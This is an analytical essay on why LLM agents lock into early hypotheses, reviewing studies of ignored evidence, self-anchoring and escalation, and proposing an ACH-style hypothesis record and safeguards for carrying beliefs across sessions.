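In one clear example of lock-in, Claude Sonnet 4.5 proposed a molecule, an isopropyl ester, and simulated its spectrum as a check. The simulation predicted a signal from six hydrogen atoms, but the signal in the real spectrum came from three. The agent noticed the mismatch and wrote, "So this isn't isopropyl ester." Two messages later, it noted that simulations can have errors and, without checking whether this one did, submitted the isopropyl ester as its final answer.

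The headline percentages count traces in which a pattern occurred at all. An agent that makes thirty queries and leaves one result unused falls into the 68%, so the figure does not mean that agents ignored 68% of the evidence. The 71% includes any agent whose first hypothesis was right and needed no revision. The 26% is a share of all traces, including those in which nothing refuted the hypothesis.

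The differences between kinds of task support the same conclusion. Agents ignored evidence in 82% of traces in routine workflows, 66% in synthesis planning and 60% in hypothesis-driven tasks. Many results in a routine workflow, such as confirmation that a file exists, need no further thought. The rate is lowest in the tasks where ignoring evidence matters most, although 60% is still high. Ríos-García and colleagues instead emphasise that agents reason in much the same way whatever the task demands.

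The breakdown by model is more informative:

| Pattern in the trace | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some evidence ignored | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| No belief ever updated | 57% | 78% | 82% |
| Hypothesis revised after refutation | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| Contradiction left unresolved | 23% | 24% | 8% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best performer, revised its hypotheses most often but was also the most likely to leave some evidence unused. It made the most tool calls, so it had more results to leave unused. The last row is the closest measure of lock-in because it requires both a contradiction and a failure to deal with it. By that measure, lock-in is much less common than the 68% and 71% figures suggest.

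The labelling adds more uncertainty. The percentages come from a sample, which an appendix puts at 626 traces, and the labeller was also one of the models under test. Experts who checked 25 traces agreed with 95.7% of its labels. But the labeller had instructions to omit any link it was unsure of, and each missing link can make evidence look ignored. The experts seem mostly to have judged the labels that were there, so they would have caught few missing links. The appendix also gives Claude's rate of revision after refutation as 41% in a table but 4% in the text. Agents probably do often fail to use the evidence they gather, and the human coding by Lu and colleagues supports this finding, but the exact rates are not reliable enough to serve as a benchmark.

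### The model or the scaffold

Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that better scaffolds will not fix these faults. In their statistical model, the language model's reasoning ability accounts for 41.4% of the explained variation in success and the task for 30.1%, while the scaffold accounts for only 1.5%. If that held generally, builders could do little about lock-in except wait for better models.

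But the study compared only two scaffolds, and they were very similar. In ReAct, the model writes its reasoning and its commands in one stream of text, and in the other it issues commands through a structured interface. Neither keeps a list of rival hypotheses, has a separate reviewer or uses elaborate memory management. Ríos-García and colleagues acknowledge that their scores show what minimal scaffolds can achieve. A builder can therefore conclude from the 1.5% that switching between these two designs won't help much.

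Lu and colleagues compared nine frameworks on the same Qwen model, and accuracy ranged from 42.6% to 79.6%. The three best frameworks scored within two points of one another, while replacing Qwen with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one of them added almost eleven points. The choice of model therefore matters more than the choice among good frameworks, but a poor framework can lower accuracy by far more than a better model raises it.

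Some of the weaker frameworks were also designed to commit early. OpenRCA stopped as soon as it could produce an answer, and scored 46.6%. Graph of States fixed its hypotheses at the start and tested only the most credible one within three retrieval steps, and scored 48.2%. The frameworks differed in other ways too, including their access to data, so these scores do not isolate the effect of committing early. But these designs show that a scaffold can make a model narrow its search when it might otherwise have kept looking.

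### Starting from someone else's mistakes

Ríos-García and colleagues also tested cause and effect more directly. They inserted the steps of an earlier run into an agent's history, as if the agent had taken them itself, and let it continue. When they inserted nearly all of a failed run in the ion and spectrum tasks, success fell to 12% or less. In the routine task of training a predictive model, agents still succeeded at least 40% of the time.

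Good beginnings did not help in the same way. In the hypothesis-driven tasks, agents given one or two steps from a successful run did no better. They improved only when given nearly the whole run, which already contained most of the evidence and much of the interpretation.

Ríos-García and colleagues attribute the collapse after failed runs to strong anchoring on erroneous reasoning. That is plausible, but the replay also repeated every tool call. The sample in the ion task is limited, so an agent that inherited a failed run may also have had little sample left to test. A cleaner experiment would replay the bad reasoning and then restore the sample. Errors passed between sessions through notes raise a similar problem.

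### Seeing its own first answer

An agent's history contains its own earlier conclusions, and seeing them may make it more confident. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* by deleting a model's answer from the text and asking again, which would be impossible with people because they remember their answers.

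The researchers asked models which of two figures was the latitude of a given city. For the main model, Gemma 3 12B, they calculated confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the two options, adjusted to match how often it was right. A second prompt either showed the model its first answer or replaced it with "xx". The prompt also described advice from another language model with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. This adviser was fictional, so the researchers could make it agree, disagree or give no answer. The model then made its final choice. Combining these conditions gave 36 versions of each of 2,000 questions.

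The model changed its answer in 32.5% of trials when its first answer was hidden, but in only 13.1% when it was visible. When the answer was visible and the adviser gave no opinion, the model never changed it, and its confidence was on average 0.21 higher than it should have been. Kumaran and colleagues call this a choice-supportive bias. The visible answer added no evidence about the city, so it should not have raised the model's confidence.

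Three further experiments narrowed down the cause:

- To see whether the model was just copying, they showed it a wrong answer to an easy question about which number was even, as though it had given that answer itself. It changed the answer in 74.5% of trials, so it was still reading the question.
- To see whether text in the prompt simply outweighs knowledge from training, they invented cities and put all their latitudes in the prompt. The bias was about as large as before.
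- To see whether it mattered whose answer it was, they told the model that the visible answer came from another language model of similar size. The bias disappeared, with changes of mind in 33.2% of trials when the answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden.

The last result is the most useful for builders. It suggests that the model sticks to its earlier answer because it treats that answer as its own, and that a scaffold might weaken this tendency by presenting an old conclusion as a colleague's. But the test used a two-option question with a single follow-up, so relabelling a note may not have the same effect on an agent eight hours into an investigation.

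In the same experiment, the model also showed the opposite fault by overreacting to disagreement. When the adviser disagreed, the model changed its mind in 85.0% of trials with its first answer hidden and 39.2% with it visible. Kumaran and colleagues found that, with the first answer hidden, the model's confidence changed 2.58 times as much as Bayes' rule requires after opposing advice, but only about 1.1 times as much after supporting advice.

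Suppose the model is 0.80 confident in its answer and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. The correct new confidence is

(0.80 × 0.30) / (0.80 × 0.30 + 0.20 × 0.70) = 0.63

so the model should become less sure but keep its answer. If it moves 2.58 times as far, its confidence falls to about 0.37 and it switches. The model gave way even to worthless advice. An adviser with 50% accuracy on a two-option question is tossing a coin, and the prompt stated that 50% was chance. Yet with its first answer hidden, the model switched more often than not unless its initial confidence was above about 0.77.

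A model can therefore be too attached to its own answer and too easily swayed by criticism at the same time, and the two faults partly offset each other. After opposing advice, its final confidence was on average 0.30 too low when its first answer was hidden, but only 0.09 too high when the answer was visible. A builder who hid an agent's earlier conclusions to keep it from clinging to them might make its overreaction to criticism considerably worse. It would be safer to weaken both faults at once, for example by hiding the conclusions and requiring the agent to estimate a critic's reliability before responding.

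Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings may have made models too deferential to others, but they did not test this. They also note that the pattern does not look like confirmation bias, since the model gave supporting advice roughly its proper weight. However, the experimenters supplied the advice, and an agent that chooses its own searches has many more opportunities to favour its hypothesis.

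GPT-4o and the larger Gemma 3 27B showed both faults. The reasoning model o1-preview was also more likely to keep an answer it could see, although the researchers could not measure its confidence in the same way. DeepSeek 7B did not follow the advice well enough for a comparison.

### Investing more in a failing plan

Barry Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976) is the classic experiment on escalation of commitment in people. Business students played an executive at a company that had given research money to one of its two divisions. Some students had chosen the division themselves, while others read that a predecessor had chosen it. The students then saw how both divisions had performed and split another $20 million between the two. Those who had chosen a division and then watched it fail gave it about $13 million. In the other groups, the division that had received the first grant got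 about $8 million to $9.5 million.

In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) adapted this task to OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini and ran 6,500 trials. Acting alone, the model did the opposite of Staw's students, giving the failing division an average of only $4.65 million of the $20 million after bad results. On this evidence, a builder has little reason to expect escalation from a single agent that is shown the results and plainly told to invest well.

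The results were very different when the researchers added other agents or personal pressure. Pairs of agents deliberating as peers escalated in 99.2% of trials, compared with 46.2% when one agent ranked above the other. When the prompt instead gave the model a role with heavy personal stakes in the failing division, the model allocated 69% of the money to that division.

That last figure may reflect role-play more than the model's own judgement. A model that reads about an executive with a lot to lose may write what such an executive would plausibly do. Running the same role with no earlier investment would help separate the two readings. If the model still gave the division about 69%, the stakes would explain the result, rather than the earlier investment. Either way, the money goes to the wrong place, which is a practical reason not to tell an agent that its reputation depends on a particular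 plan.

The result for peers is more worrying because builders often add a second agent to catch mistakes. Two copies of one model are likely to share the same errors, and they can lead each other to a poor decision that neither would have made alone. But the study used only one model, so the finding needs repeating with pairs of different models before anyone concludes that peer review between agents causes escalation.

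In another version of the experiment, the model acted as an adviser. Its pooled approval rate of 26% combines good and bad plans, so it does not measure escalation. A perfect adviser, approving every good plan and no bad ones, would have a pooled rate equal to the share of plans that were good.

These investments were also all described in a prompt. An agent that has spent five hours on a patch has its own work in its context, including the reasons it gave for starting. The effect Kumaran and colleagues found for a model's own answers might make that work harder to abandon than an investment the agent has only read about, but the investment task does not test this.

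### Newer models

Most of these experiments used models that are now old. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen 3.5 Plus, from early 2026, are among the newest, and their failure rates in fault diagnosis may already overstate those of current systems. Epoch AI, a research group, later tested six recent models on tasks from its own staff's work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). In research tasks, the models relied on their first attempts, reused existing ideas, and preferred their own output to better work by people.

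This suggests that stronger models still settle early, but it is weaker evidence of lock-in than it first appears. A model that isn't locked in may still submit its first attempt because it judges further work not worth the effort, or because it cannot tell that the attempt is poor. The model's preference for its own output resembles choice-supportive bias, but the model might also have a different idea of what good research looks like. Hiding who wrote each piece, or crediting the model's work to someone else, would help distinguish these two explanations.

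The change-of-mind experiment would be easy to repeat on current models, because counting how often a model changes its first answer, when that answer is shown to it or hidden from it, requires only the model's answers. Measuring confidence as Kumaran and colleagues did also requires access to the model's internal probabilities, which developers of commercial models often withhold.

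## Recording rival hypotheses and scoring the evidence

An agent with a written list of rival explanations can check each new finding against all of them, where it might otherwise check only its favourite. Intelligence analysts have a method for this called Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH). *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999) presents ACH as a remedy for analysts' tendency to pick the answer that seems most likely and look for supporting evidence only until they have enough. Much of that evidence usually fits other answers too.

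### The eight steps of ACH

The analyst starts by listing every explanation worth examining, ideally with colleagues who see the problem differently. A list of more than about seven becomes unmanageable. Heuer distinguishes unproven hypotheses, which have no supporting evidence yet, from disproved ones, which have evidence against them. If analysts drop the unproven ones early, nobody looks for the evidence that might support them. Before India's nuclear tests in 1998, US intelligence had reported no indication that a test was near. If analysts had listed the hypothesis that India was preparing a test and hiding it, they would have had to ask whether they could expect to see any signs of it.

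The second step is to list the evidence, including assumptions and expected evidence that is missing. For each hypothesis, the analyst asks what should be visible if it were true. In the outage example, a faulty switch should also disrupt the other services connected to it, so if those services are healthy, the analyst adds that to the list.

In the third step, the analyst draws a matrix with hypotheses across the top and evidence down the side, and marks each cell as consistent, inconsistent or not applicable. Heuer wants analysts to fill it in one row at a time, judging each piece of evidence against every hypothesis, because working down one column would bring back the habit of collecting support for one answer.

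Suppose the agent investigating the outage now reads the disk's log and finds that disk delays began before the first error (E3). E3 has probability 0.7 if the disk is failing and 0.2 if the cause is a leak or a bad switch, since disks also slow down for other reasons. The matrix below shows the ACH marks with the probabilities beside them.

| Evidence | H1: memory leak | H2: failing disk | H3: faulty switch |
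|---|---|---|---|
| E1: high memory use | Consistent (0.9) | Consistent (0.8) | Consistent (0.8) |
| E2: errors persist after the rollback | Inconsistent (0.05) | Consistent (0.8) | Consistent (0.8) |
| E3: disk delays began before the first error | Inconsistent (0.2) | Consistent (0.7) | Inconsistent (0.2) |
| Number of inconsistencies | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Probability after E1, E2 and E3 | 0.04 | 0.88 | 0.08 |

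The fourth step removes evidence that doesn't help separate the hypotheses. It removes E1, which fits all three, and this changes the final probabilities by less than half a percentage point. Heuer tells analysts to keep such items in a separate list, which matters because a new hypothesis can make them diagnostic. For example, an expired security certificate could cause errors without using extra memory, so E1 would count against that hypothesis.

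Next, the analyst ranks the hypotheses by how little evidence contradicts them. Heuer reasons that any amount of supporting evidence may also fit a rival, whereas one solid contrary fact can be enough to reject a hypothesis. The disk comes first with no inconsistencies, then the switch with one and the leak with two.

The sixth step tests how far the ranking depends on a few pieces of evidence. If the rollback never reached half the servers and the agent discards E2, the probabilities become 0.37 for the leak, 0.58 for the disk and 0.05 for the switch. If it discards E3 instead, they return to 0.10, 0.68 and 0.23. The disk leads either way, but the case against the leak depends heavily on the rollback, so the agent should check the rollback first. Heuer advises going back to the original material, which here means the deployment log rather than a note about it.

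The analyst then reports a numerical probability for every hypothesis because, as Heuer points out, the "probably" in "probably the disk" could mean anything from 55% to 85%. Finally, the analyst names future observations that would change the ranking, such as errors that continue after someone replaces the disk. Writing these down in advance makes it harder to explain them away later.

### The count and Bayes' rule

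The inconsistency count and Bayes' rule rank the three causes in the same order. But the count does not show how much more probable one cause is than another, and it does not include the starting probabilities. If the agent had never tried the rollback, the leak and the switch would tie with one inconsistency each, even though the leak would be nearly seven times as probable (0.37 against 0.05).

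Heuer calls the ranking rough and insists that the analyst, not the matrix, must make the decision. An experienced analyst might notice that the tie looks wrong, but a scaffold that adds up the marks and passes the top-ranked hypothesis to the next session has no such check, so agents need a better scoring rule than a count.

One problem with the count is that it treats weak evidence the same as strong evidence. Suppose the agent has E2 and also knows that the disk is only a year old and that it passed a quick self-test last week. Each of these two minor facts has probability 0.4 if the disk is failing and 0.6 if the leak is the cause, and the agent marks anything below 0.5 as inconsistent. The disk then has two inconsistencies and the leak has one, so the count favours the leak. But E2 favours the disk by 16 to 1, while the two minor facts together favour the leak by only 2.25 to 1 (1.5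 × 1.5). Overall, the evidence favours the disk by about 7 to 1.

Instead of a plus or minus sign, the agent can write a probability in each cell of the matrix, as Heuer suggests for some cases. This is the probability of seeing that item of evidence if the hypothesis were true. A program can then apply Bayes' rule to the whole matrix. The probabilities will be rough, but even a rough 0.05 records how unlikely the item would be under the hypothesis, which a minus sign does not.

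Using probabilities doesn't correct for counting the same evidence several times. Suppose three dashboards show the disk delays, but one sensor feeds all three. An agent that enters three rows will apply E3's likelihood ratio of 3.5 three times, for a combined ratio of almost 43. Its probability for the disk rises to 0.99, when it should stay at 0.88. The agent also counts three inconsistencies against the switch instead of one.

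The agent should record the source of each piece of evidence and score pieces from the same source as a single row. When sources overlap only partly, it can ask how probable the second piece is under each hypothesis, given the first. If two dashboards reporting an outage share a sensor, the second reading is almost certain given the first, whatever caused the outage, so it adds almost nothing.

The true cause may also be missing from the list. Both methods then select the best of the wrong answers, and Bayes' rule can give it a high probability, because it divides all the probability among the listed hypotheses.

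An entry for "something else" helps here. Suppose the agent gives this entry a probability of 0.10 at the start, reduces those of the three named causes in proportion, and gives E1, E2 and E3 the same probabilities under "something else" as under a bad switch. After all three items, the disk is at 0.81 and "something else" is at 0.09. The agent then notices that the errors always begin on the hour (E4). None of the named causes would make that likely, so it gives E4 a probability of 0.02 under each of them and 0.10 under "something else", which includes scheduled jobs. "Something else" rises to 0.32 and the disk falls to 0.60. Without the extra entry, E4 would not have changed any of the probabilities, because it was equally improbable under all three named causes.

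The 0.10 is a guess, since the agent can't derive exact predictions from an unnamed cause. The entry is mainly useful as an alarm. When its probability rises, the agent should look for new hypotheses, give each one a share of that probability, and score each against all the old evidence, including the items the agent had set aside.

### Trials with people

Controlled trials have mostly failed to show that Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) makes people more accurate or less biased, although Heuer describes it as "a surprisingly effective, proven process".

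Cheikes, Brown and colleagues tested it in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (2004, republished by Lehner and colleagues in 2008). Their participants were 24 employees of a research company, half of whom had worked as intelligence analysts. They investigated the 1989 explosion on the battleship USS Iowa, which might have been caused by a crewman ramming the powder too hard, a spark from friction, or a device planted by a gun captain. The participants received 60 items of evidence in four rounds. The early rounds favoured the crewman and gun captain explanations, but the researchers judged that by the end friction had the least evidence against it.

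Twelve participants learned analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) and filled in a matrix as they read the evidence. The other twelve filled in the matrix only after they had finished reading. After each round, everyone divided 100 points among the three explanations. The friction explanation ended with an average of 32 points in the ACH group and 29 in the other, and the crewman explanation still had the most points in both. ACH had no significant effect on anchoring, but the groups were so small and the answers so varied that the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

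Cheikes and colleagues also found that, in both groups, people's beliefs influenced how they scored later evidence. People read evidence as its opposite in only 14 of 984 ratings of evidence that bore on a hypothesis. Much more often, they gave extra weight to evidence for the explanation they already preferred. This supports the earlier doubt about Rabin and Schrag's model, in which people reverse contrary evidence. A reviewer who checks an agent's scoring only for reversed readings may therefore miss most of the bias.

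Among people with no experience as analysts, the correlation between prior confidence and later scores was 0.77 without ACH and 0.19 with it. Experienced analysts showed no significant difference. The first result is encouraging, but it compares seven people with five, and the statistical test treated several measurements from each person as independent. The two groups also scored the evidence at different times, which might explain some of the gap.

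Dhami, Mandel and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 50 British intelligence analysts, half of whom were trained in Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH). The task had four hypotheses and twelve items of evidence. In papers from 2018 and 2019, they reported that the trained group was no more accurate than the untrained group, and possibly less accurate, and that its probabilities were less coherent. But 80% of the untrained group arranged the evidence in a matrix on their own initiative, and most of the trained group ignored the instruction to judge hypotheses only by the evidence against them. The trial shows that the training did not help, but it is weaker evidence about what would happen if people followed the method closely.

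Maegherman and colleagues (2020) gave 191 law students a case against a suspect and let them choose what further evidence to collect. Students trained in analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) did no better than students who had only read about cognitive bias. Both groups mostly asked questions that might clear the suspect, so there was little bias for ACH to remove. Only about a third of the ACH group reported using the matrix.

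Another British experiment tested the version of ACH that the Cabinet Office taught to the country's intelligence services, using a scenario based on intelligence about Iraqi weapons. ACH did not significantly reduce confirmation bias or the effect of the order in which evidence arrived. This sample was also small, so the experiment had less than a 50% chance of detecting an effect of half a standard deviation.

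The layout of the matrix may also matter. Researchers gave 161 staff and students at a British university problems in which each item was already marked as consistent or inconsistent. Overall, 57% chose the answer that the supporting evidence alone would suggest. Most people avoided this when the hypotheses were in rows and the evidence was in columns, but not when they saw ACH's usual layout or plain text. The researchers suggest that people find it easier to read across than down. That explanation has no obvious equivalent in a language model, so a builder should test both layouts on the model they use.

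The same researchers gave similar problems to 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets. About two-thirds weighed evidence on both sides, 19% relied only on supporting evidence, and 15% relied only on contrary evidence, as ACH recommends. When the credibility of the evidence changed, 98% of those who weighed both sides changed their answer. Only a third of those who relied on contrary evidence changed theirs, though that group had just nine people. Bayes' rule also uses both sides, because a likelihood ratio depends on how well each hypothesis predicts the evidence.

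### What can be said for ACH

Most of these trials gave people the hypotheses, and often the evidence too, so they did not test the first step of ACH, which is to list possibilities an analyst would otherwise miss. That step may be where the method helps most. Most of the trials were also small, and participants often departed from the instructions. Cheikes and colleagues thought their mixed results justified testing improved versions of the method.

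Heuer also recommends the matrix because it leaves an audit trail, so people who disagree can find the cell where their judgements differ. This benefit doesn't depend on accuracy, and the trials did not measure it, so their results don't count against it. It is especially valuable with an agent whose trace runs to thousands of pages. The trials also don't undermine the idea of diagnostic evidence, which follows from Bayes' rule whether or not people find the matrix helpful.

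The case for the inconsistency count is much weaker. It discards information, and the trials provide no evidence that this improves judgement. They also don't show that filling in a matrix removes bias by itself, and a biased analyst or agent can fill in the cells in a biased way.

### Structured techniques in language models

*Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested language models with techniques from intelligence analysis. Its benchmark, HypoArena, has 988 cases built from research papers, financial filings, accident reports and accounts of computer outages. The researchers removed the conclusions from each source and asked models to propose hypotheses from the remaining facts. A language model then picked the better answer in each pair, and the researchers turned its choices into ratings.

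Fifteen models answered each case directly, and then again with a library of twelve techniques to choose from. These included ACH, brainstorming, building a timeline and arguing against the leading hypothesis. Nine models improved with the library and six got worse. Kimi K2.5, the weakest model, gained 88 points, and its win rate rose from 12% to 21%. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the strongest, lost 58 points, and its win rate fell from 72% to 57%. Across all the models, the size of the change was almost unrelated to a model's initial strength.

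Zhong and colleagues stress this variation between models, but their detailed ratings also show a clear pattern across subjects:

| Subject | Hypotheses in each answer | Models that improved, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety investigation | Several | 12 |
| Financial analysis | Several | 11 |
| IT operations | Several | 10 |
| Machine learning | One | 5 |
| Social science | One | 4 |
| Biomedical science | One | 2 |

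The techniques usually helped when a model could submit several hypotheses and usually hurt when it could submit only one. One possible reason is what Zhong and colleagues call candidate compression. In several cases they inspected, models developed many plausible ideas during the analysis, then left most of them out of the final answer. But in the one-hypothesis cases, models also had to propose a research idea instead of a diagnosis, so the number of hypotheses may not be the cause. Opus did slightly worse with the techniques even in the three subjects where it could submit several hypotheses.

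These results provide little evidence about ACH in particular, because the models chose their own mix of techniques. The ratings also measure how good a set of hypotheses looks to a judge, and a second judge agreed on only 66% of individual comparisons. The results modestly support using structured analysis in an agent that investigates outages, provided that the builder tests it on the agent's model and the agent saves the rival hypotheses it finds.

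### Agents that keep a hypothesis record

Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, built a record of hypotheses into an agent's tools. In their Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, each hypothesis has an identifier, a statement, a predicted observation, a probability and a list of the hypotheses it came from. Each is also marked as proposed, under test, supported, refuted or dormant. The agent can add to a hypothesis's log but cannot change or delete earlier entries.

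To change a probability, the agent has to attach evidence and give a reason. If the evidence comes from a calculation or analysis, the agent must also certify that the result is trustworthy. The software lets the agent mark a hypothesis as supported only if its probability is 0.8 or above, and as refuted only if it is 0.2 or below. Under these rules, the agent in the outage example could mark the disk as supported and the other two causes as refuted, even though the switch would still have a probability of 0.08.

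The researchers compared this agent with one that planned its work but had no record. Each agent used GPT-5.5 in three runs to investigate which crystal structures a computer model of atomic forces favors. The planning agent spent 83% of its relevant steps on tests and never explicitly updated a belief. The agent with the record followed 78% of its evidence steps with a belief update.

Part of that difference comes from the design. For one agent, attaching evidence that changed a probability automatically counted as a belief update, while for the other, a language model had to find updates in free text. Takahara and Mizoguchi showed that the protocol makes an agent's reasoning easier to inspect, but they did not measure whether the record led to more accurate conclusions.

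Across the three research tasks, every hypothesis with a starting probability above 0.7 ended as supported. Takahara and Mizoguchi acknowledge that the agent may have judged these hypotheses well or may not have tested them hard enough. Hypotheses made by merging earlier ones started at 0.81 on average, already above the threshold for support, and a threshold does little to prevent lock-in if the agent can set a starting probability above it.

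Weaker models had trouble keeping the record. GPT-5.4-mini left 36% of its hypotheses unresolved. In one run, GPT-4.1 proposed three hypotheses and ran calculations but never attached the results to any of the hypotheses.

*Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence of an effect on accuracy. It describes EpiCompass, a newer system that keeps hypotheses in a tree and records whether each experiment supports, contradicts or is neutral toward each hypothesis. In tests, an agent had to discover a hidden law, such as an altered law of gravity, by running experiments. When the agent proposed a new hypothesis, the software compared the hypothesis's prediction with every earlier experiment. When the agent first tried to submit an answer, the software showed it the whole tree and let it reconsider.

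With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the agent correctly identified 60.9% of physical laws, up from 46.6% for a basic agent with the same experimental limits. On a set of chemistry problems, accuracy rose from 64.2% to 79.0%. Two other models also improved on both. A failure close to lock-in, in which the agent recognised a conflict with its hypothesis but did not revise it, fell from 15.7% to 9.5% of the physics runs.

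Besides adding the record, Yu and colleagues had the agent choose among four candidates whenever it proposed a hypothesis. They then removed the parts one after another to see what each contributed. Without belief updates, accuracy fell by 3 points in physics and 11 in chemistry. Removing the final review as well lowered accuracy by a further 3 or 4 points. Removing the choice among candidates then lowered it by another 7 points in physics and none in chemistry. Updating beliefs seems to help, but how much depends on the task.

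EpiCompass also had the advantage that its hypotheses were formulas, so a program could calculate what each one predicted and compare that with the result. An agent investigating an outage would usually lack this advantage. A program can't calculate a list of log entries from a hypothesis like "the disk is failing", so the model has to judge how well each entry fits, and its leading hypothesis may bias that judgement.

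EpiCompass assigns probabilities that add up to 1 across the listed hypotheses, which leaves none for "something else". A separate list of open directions partly makes up for this by showing the agent which experiments no hypothesis explains, which inputs it has barely varied, and which pairs of hypotheses agree on every experiment so far. This kind of list would also work well in an outage investigation, where it would show "errors begin on the hour" as unexplained.

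### A template for the hypothesis record

The template below combines the useful parts of ACH with the fixes described above. No trial has tested this exact combination. The agent fills in the fields, but a program should do the arithmetic. People often get it wrong (92% of the Dutch group gave probabilities that did not add up to 100%), and an agent that calculates its own update can leave the leak's probability at 0.63 without anyone noticing.

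The record opens with the question it is meant to answer, such as "Why have requests to the service failed since Monday afternoon?" A question like "Where is the memory leak?" would rule out the disk and the switch before the agent had looked at anything. Each hypothesis, including "something else", then has these fields:

| Field | Example | Reason for including it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier and statement | H2: a failing database disk delays requests until they time out | A precise statement makes predictions, and a fixed identifier shows when the agent has reworded it |
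| Origin | Proposed by the agent on Monday, before it had read any disk logs | A cause suggested by the user or copied from old notes is not evidence for itself |
| Starting probability, with reason | 0.27 (0.30 before making room for "something else"), because disks of this model often fail | Others can question the starting point separately from the evidence |
| Current probability | 0.81, with 0.09 for "something else" | All entries must add up to 1, so support for one cause has to come from the others |
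| Expected observations | Disk delays before errors, and no change after a rollback | The agent can notice when something it should have seen is missing |
| What would change the ranking | Errors continue after someone replaces the disk | The agent commits itself before it sees the result |
| Status, with reason | Active, or set aside because two tests contradicted it | The agent can stop spending time on a hypothesis without losing it |

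Each item of evidence has its own entry:

| Field | Example | Reason for including it |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Disk delays began at 13:52 and the first error came at 14:07 | A bare observation can be read again later, while "the disk caused the errors" is already a conclusion |
| Location of the raw data | Disk log, Monday, lines 400 to 460 | Someone can check the original after the agent has summarised its history |
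| Source | Disk sensor 3, which also feeds three dashboards | Items from one source should count once |
| Reliability | Clocks on both machines checked and found to agree | E3 means nothing if one clock is twenty minutes slow |
| Probability under each hypothesis | 0.2 for H1, 0.7 for H2, 0.2 for H3 and 0.2 for "something else" | Strong and weak evidence get different weights, and a reviewer can dispute a single number |
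| Explanations not yet tested | "The leak may have corrupted a cache", with a plan to clear the cache | An excuse for a contrary result stays visible until the agent has checked it |

Where possible, the agent should write down the probabilities before it sees the result. If it later wants to raise the 0.05 probability of E2 under the leak hypothesis after seeing the rollback, it has to record the change and give a reason. The record also needs a dated log of every change, which the agent can add to but not edit.

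It also needs a list of observations that no hypothesis explains well, and another of items the agent set aside because they did not help distinguish between the current hypotheses. The agent should read both lists whenever "something else" becomes more probable.

Filling in every field for every log line would take more effort than it was worth. Heuer thought experienced analysts could skip the full procedure except on highly controversial issues. An agent could likewise keep complete entries only for the few leading hypotheses and the evidence that distinguishes them. For a fault that takes ten minutes to find, a list of three possible causes, with a line on what would rule out each one, is probably enough.

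## Carrying beliefs from one session to the next

A hypothesis record helps only if an agent in a later session can tell which parts are observations and which are guesses. Whenever a session ends or the scaffold compacts the history, the agent can start treating a guess as a fact without any new evidence.

### How a guess hardens

Suppose that by Monday evening the agent investigating the outage has seen only the high memory use (E1). It gives the leak (H1) a probability of 0.63, the disk 0.28 and the switch 0.09. The context window fills up, and the scaffold has a model summarise the history. To keep the summary short, the model leaves out the probabilities, the other two causes and the remark that high memory use fits all three. That leaves "Cause: memory leak in Monday's release. Next: find the leak." On Tuesday the agent starts a new session from this note, which doesn't show that the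 cause was a guess, and spends the day reading application code. Its own note describes a day's work on the leak and doesn't mention the disk.

Developers partly cause this problem through the prompts they write. Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, collected 29 summarising prompts from widely used agent systems and found that 21 of them call for decisions or next steps. The summarising model therefore has to judge where the task stands as well as record what happened. Min and Chen then took 667 summaries from one system and used another model to search the tool outputs and the previous summary for a source for each entry. Of the entries listing exact identifiers, 3.4% lacked a source, compared with 21.0% of decisions and 67.7% of open tasks.

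Some of these entries did harm, although a plan can be sensible without having a source. In 29 of 35 failed runs, the action that caused the failure followed a specific summary entry, and tool outputs supported only four of those entries. In one run, a user wanted to send a friend some movie titles "as per their request". The summary reduced this to sending the movie list, so the agent sent every title, including ones the friend had not asked for. Agents presumably follow unsupported entries in many successful runs too, so these figures don't show how often such an entry leads to failure.

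Summarising can also make a remark seem more certain than it was. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) describes how memory software that extracts "facts" from conversations turns casual, hedged remarks into unhedged statements with dates attached. If a remark later goes out of date and nobody stores the correction, the agent keeps acting on the old statement.

In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the overall damage on 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three of its runs. They stopped a successful run partway through, had a model cut the history to about a tenth of its length, and let the agent continue for no more steps than the original run had left. The agent finished an average of 56.7% of the tasks across twelve summarising models, and 68.5% with the best one, Claude Opus 5. Not all of this loss comes from bad summaries, because a cut to one tenth is severe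 and an agent that succeeds three times might still fail the fourth.

The difference between search and coding tasks is more informative. In search tasks, the success rate fell from 52.9% when the cut came a quarter of the way through to 34.6% when it came three quarters of the way through. In coding tasks, it rose from 64.0% to 86.1%. An agent's code stays in its files, whereas the evidence from a search exists mostly in the history. An outage investigation is more like a search, unless the agent saves what it finds. Chen and colleagues also found that agents were more likely to stop early when a summary presented tentative evidence as settled.

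A wrong note can survive even when the agent sees evidence against it. Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *KEEPER*, traced an agent whose memory recorded that it was in a bathroom with a metal pot containing an unknown substance. The next observation showed a kitchen and an empty pot. The agent corrected the room in its memory but kept the substance, even after repeatedly observing that the pot was empty. Choi and colleagues picked this episode after the fact, so it shows only that such errors happen.

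### Counting one note four times

If Monday's note does include the 0.63, Tuesday's session should start from that number but not raise it just because the note exists. Given what the agent saw on Monday, it would have written the note whatever had caused the outage, so the note's likelihood ratio is 1.

Now suppose four later sessions each treat the note as a fresh finding that is three times likelier if the leak is the cause. The odds on the leak start at 0.63 to 0.37, or about 1.69 to 1, and after four sessions they are

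1.69 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 ≈ 137 to 1

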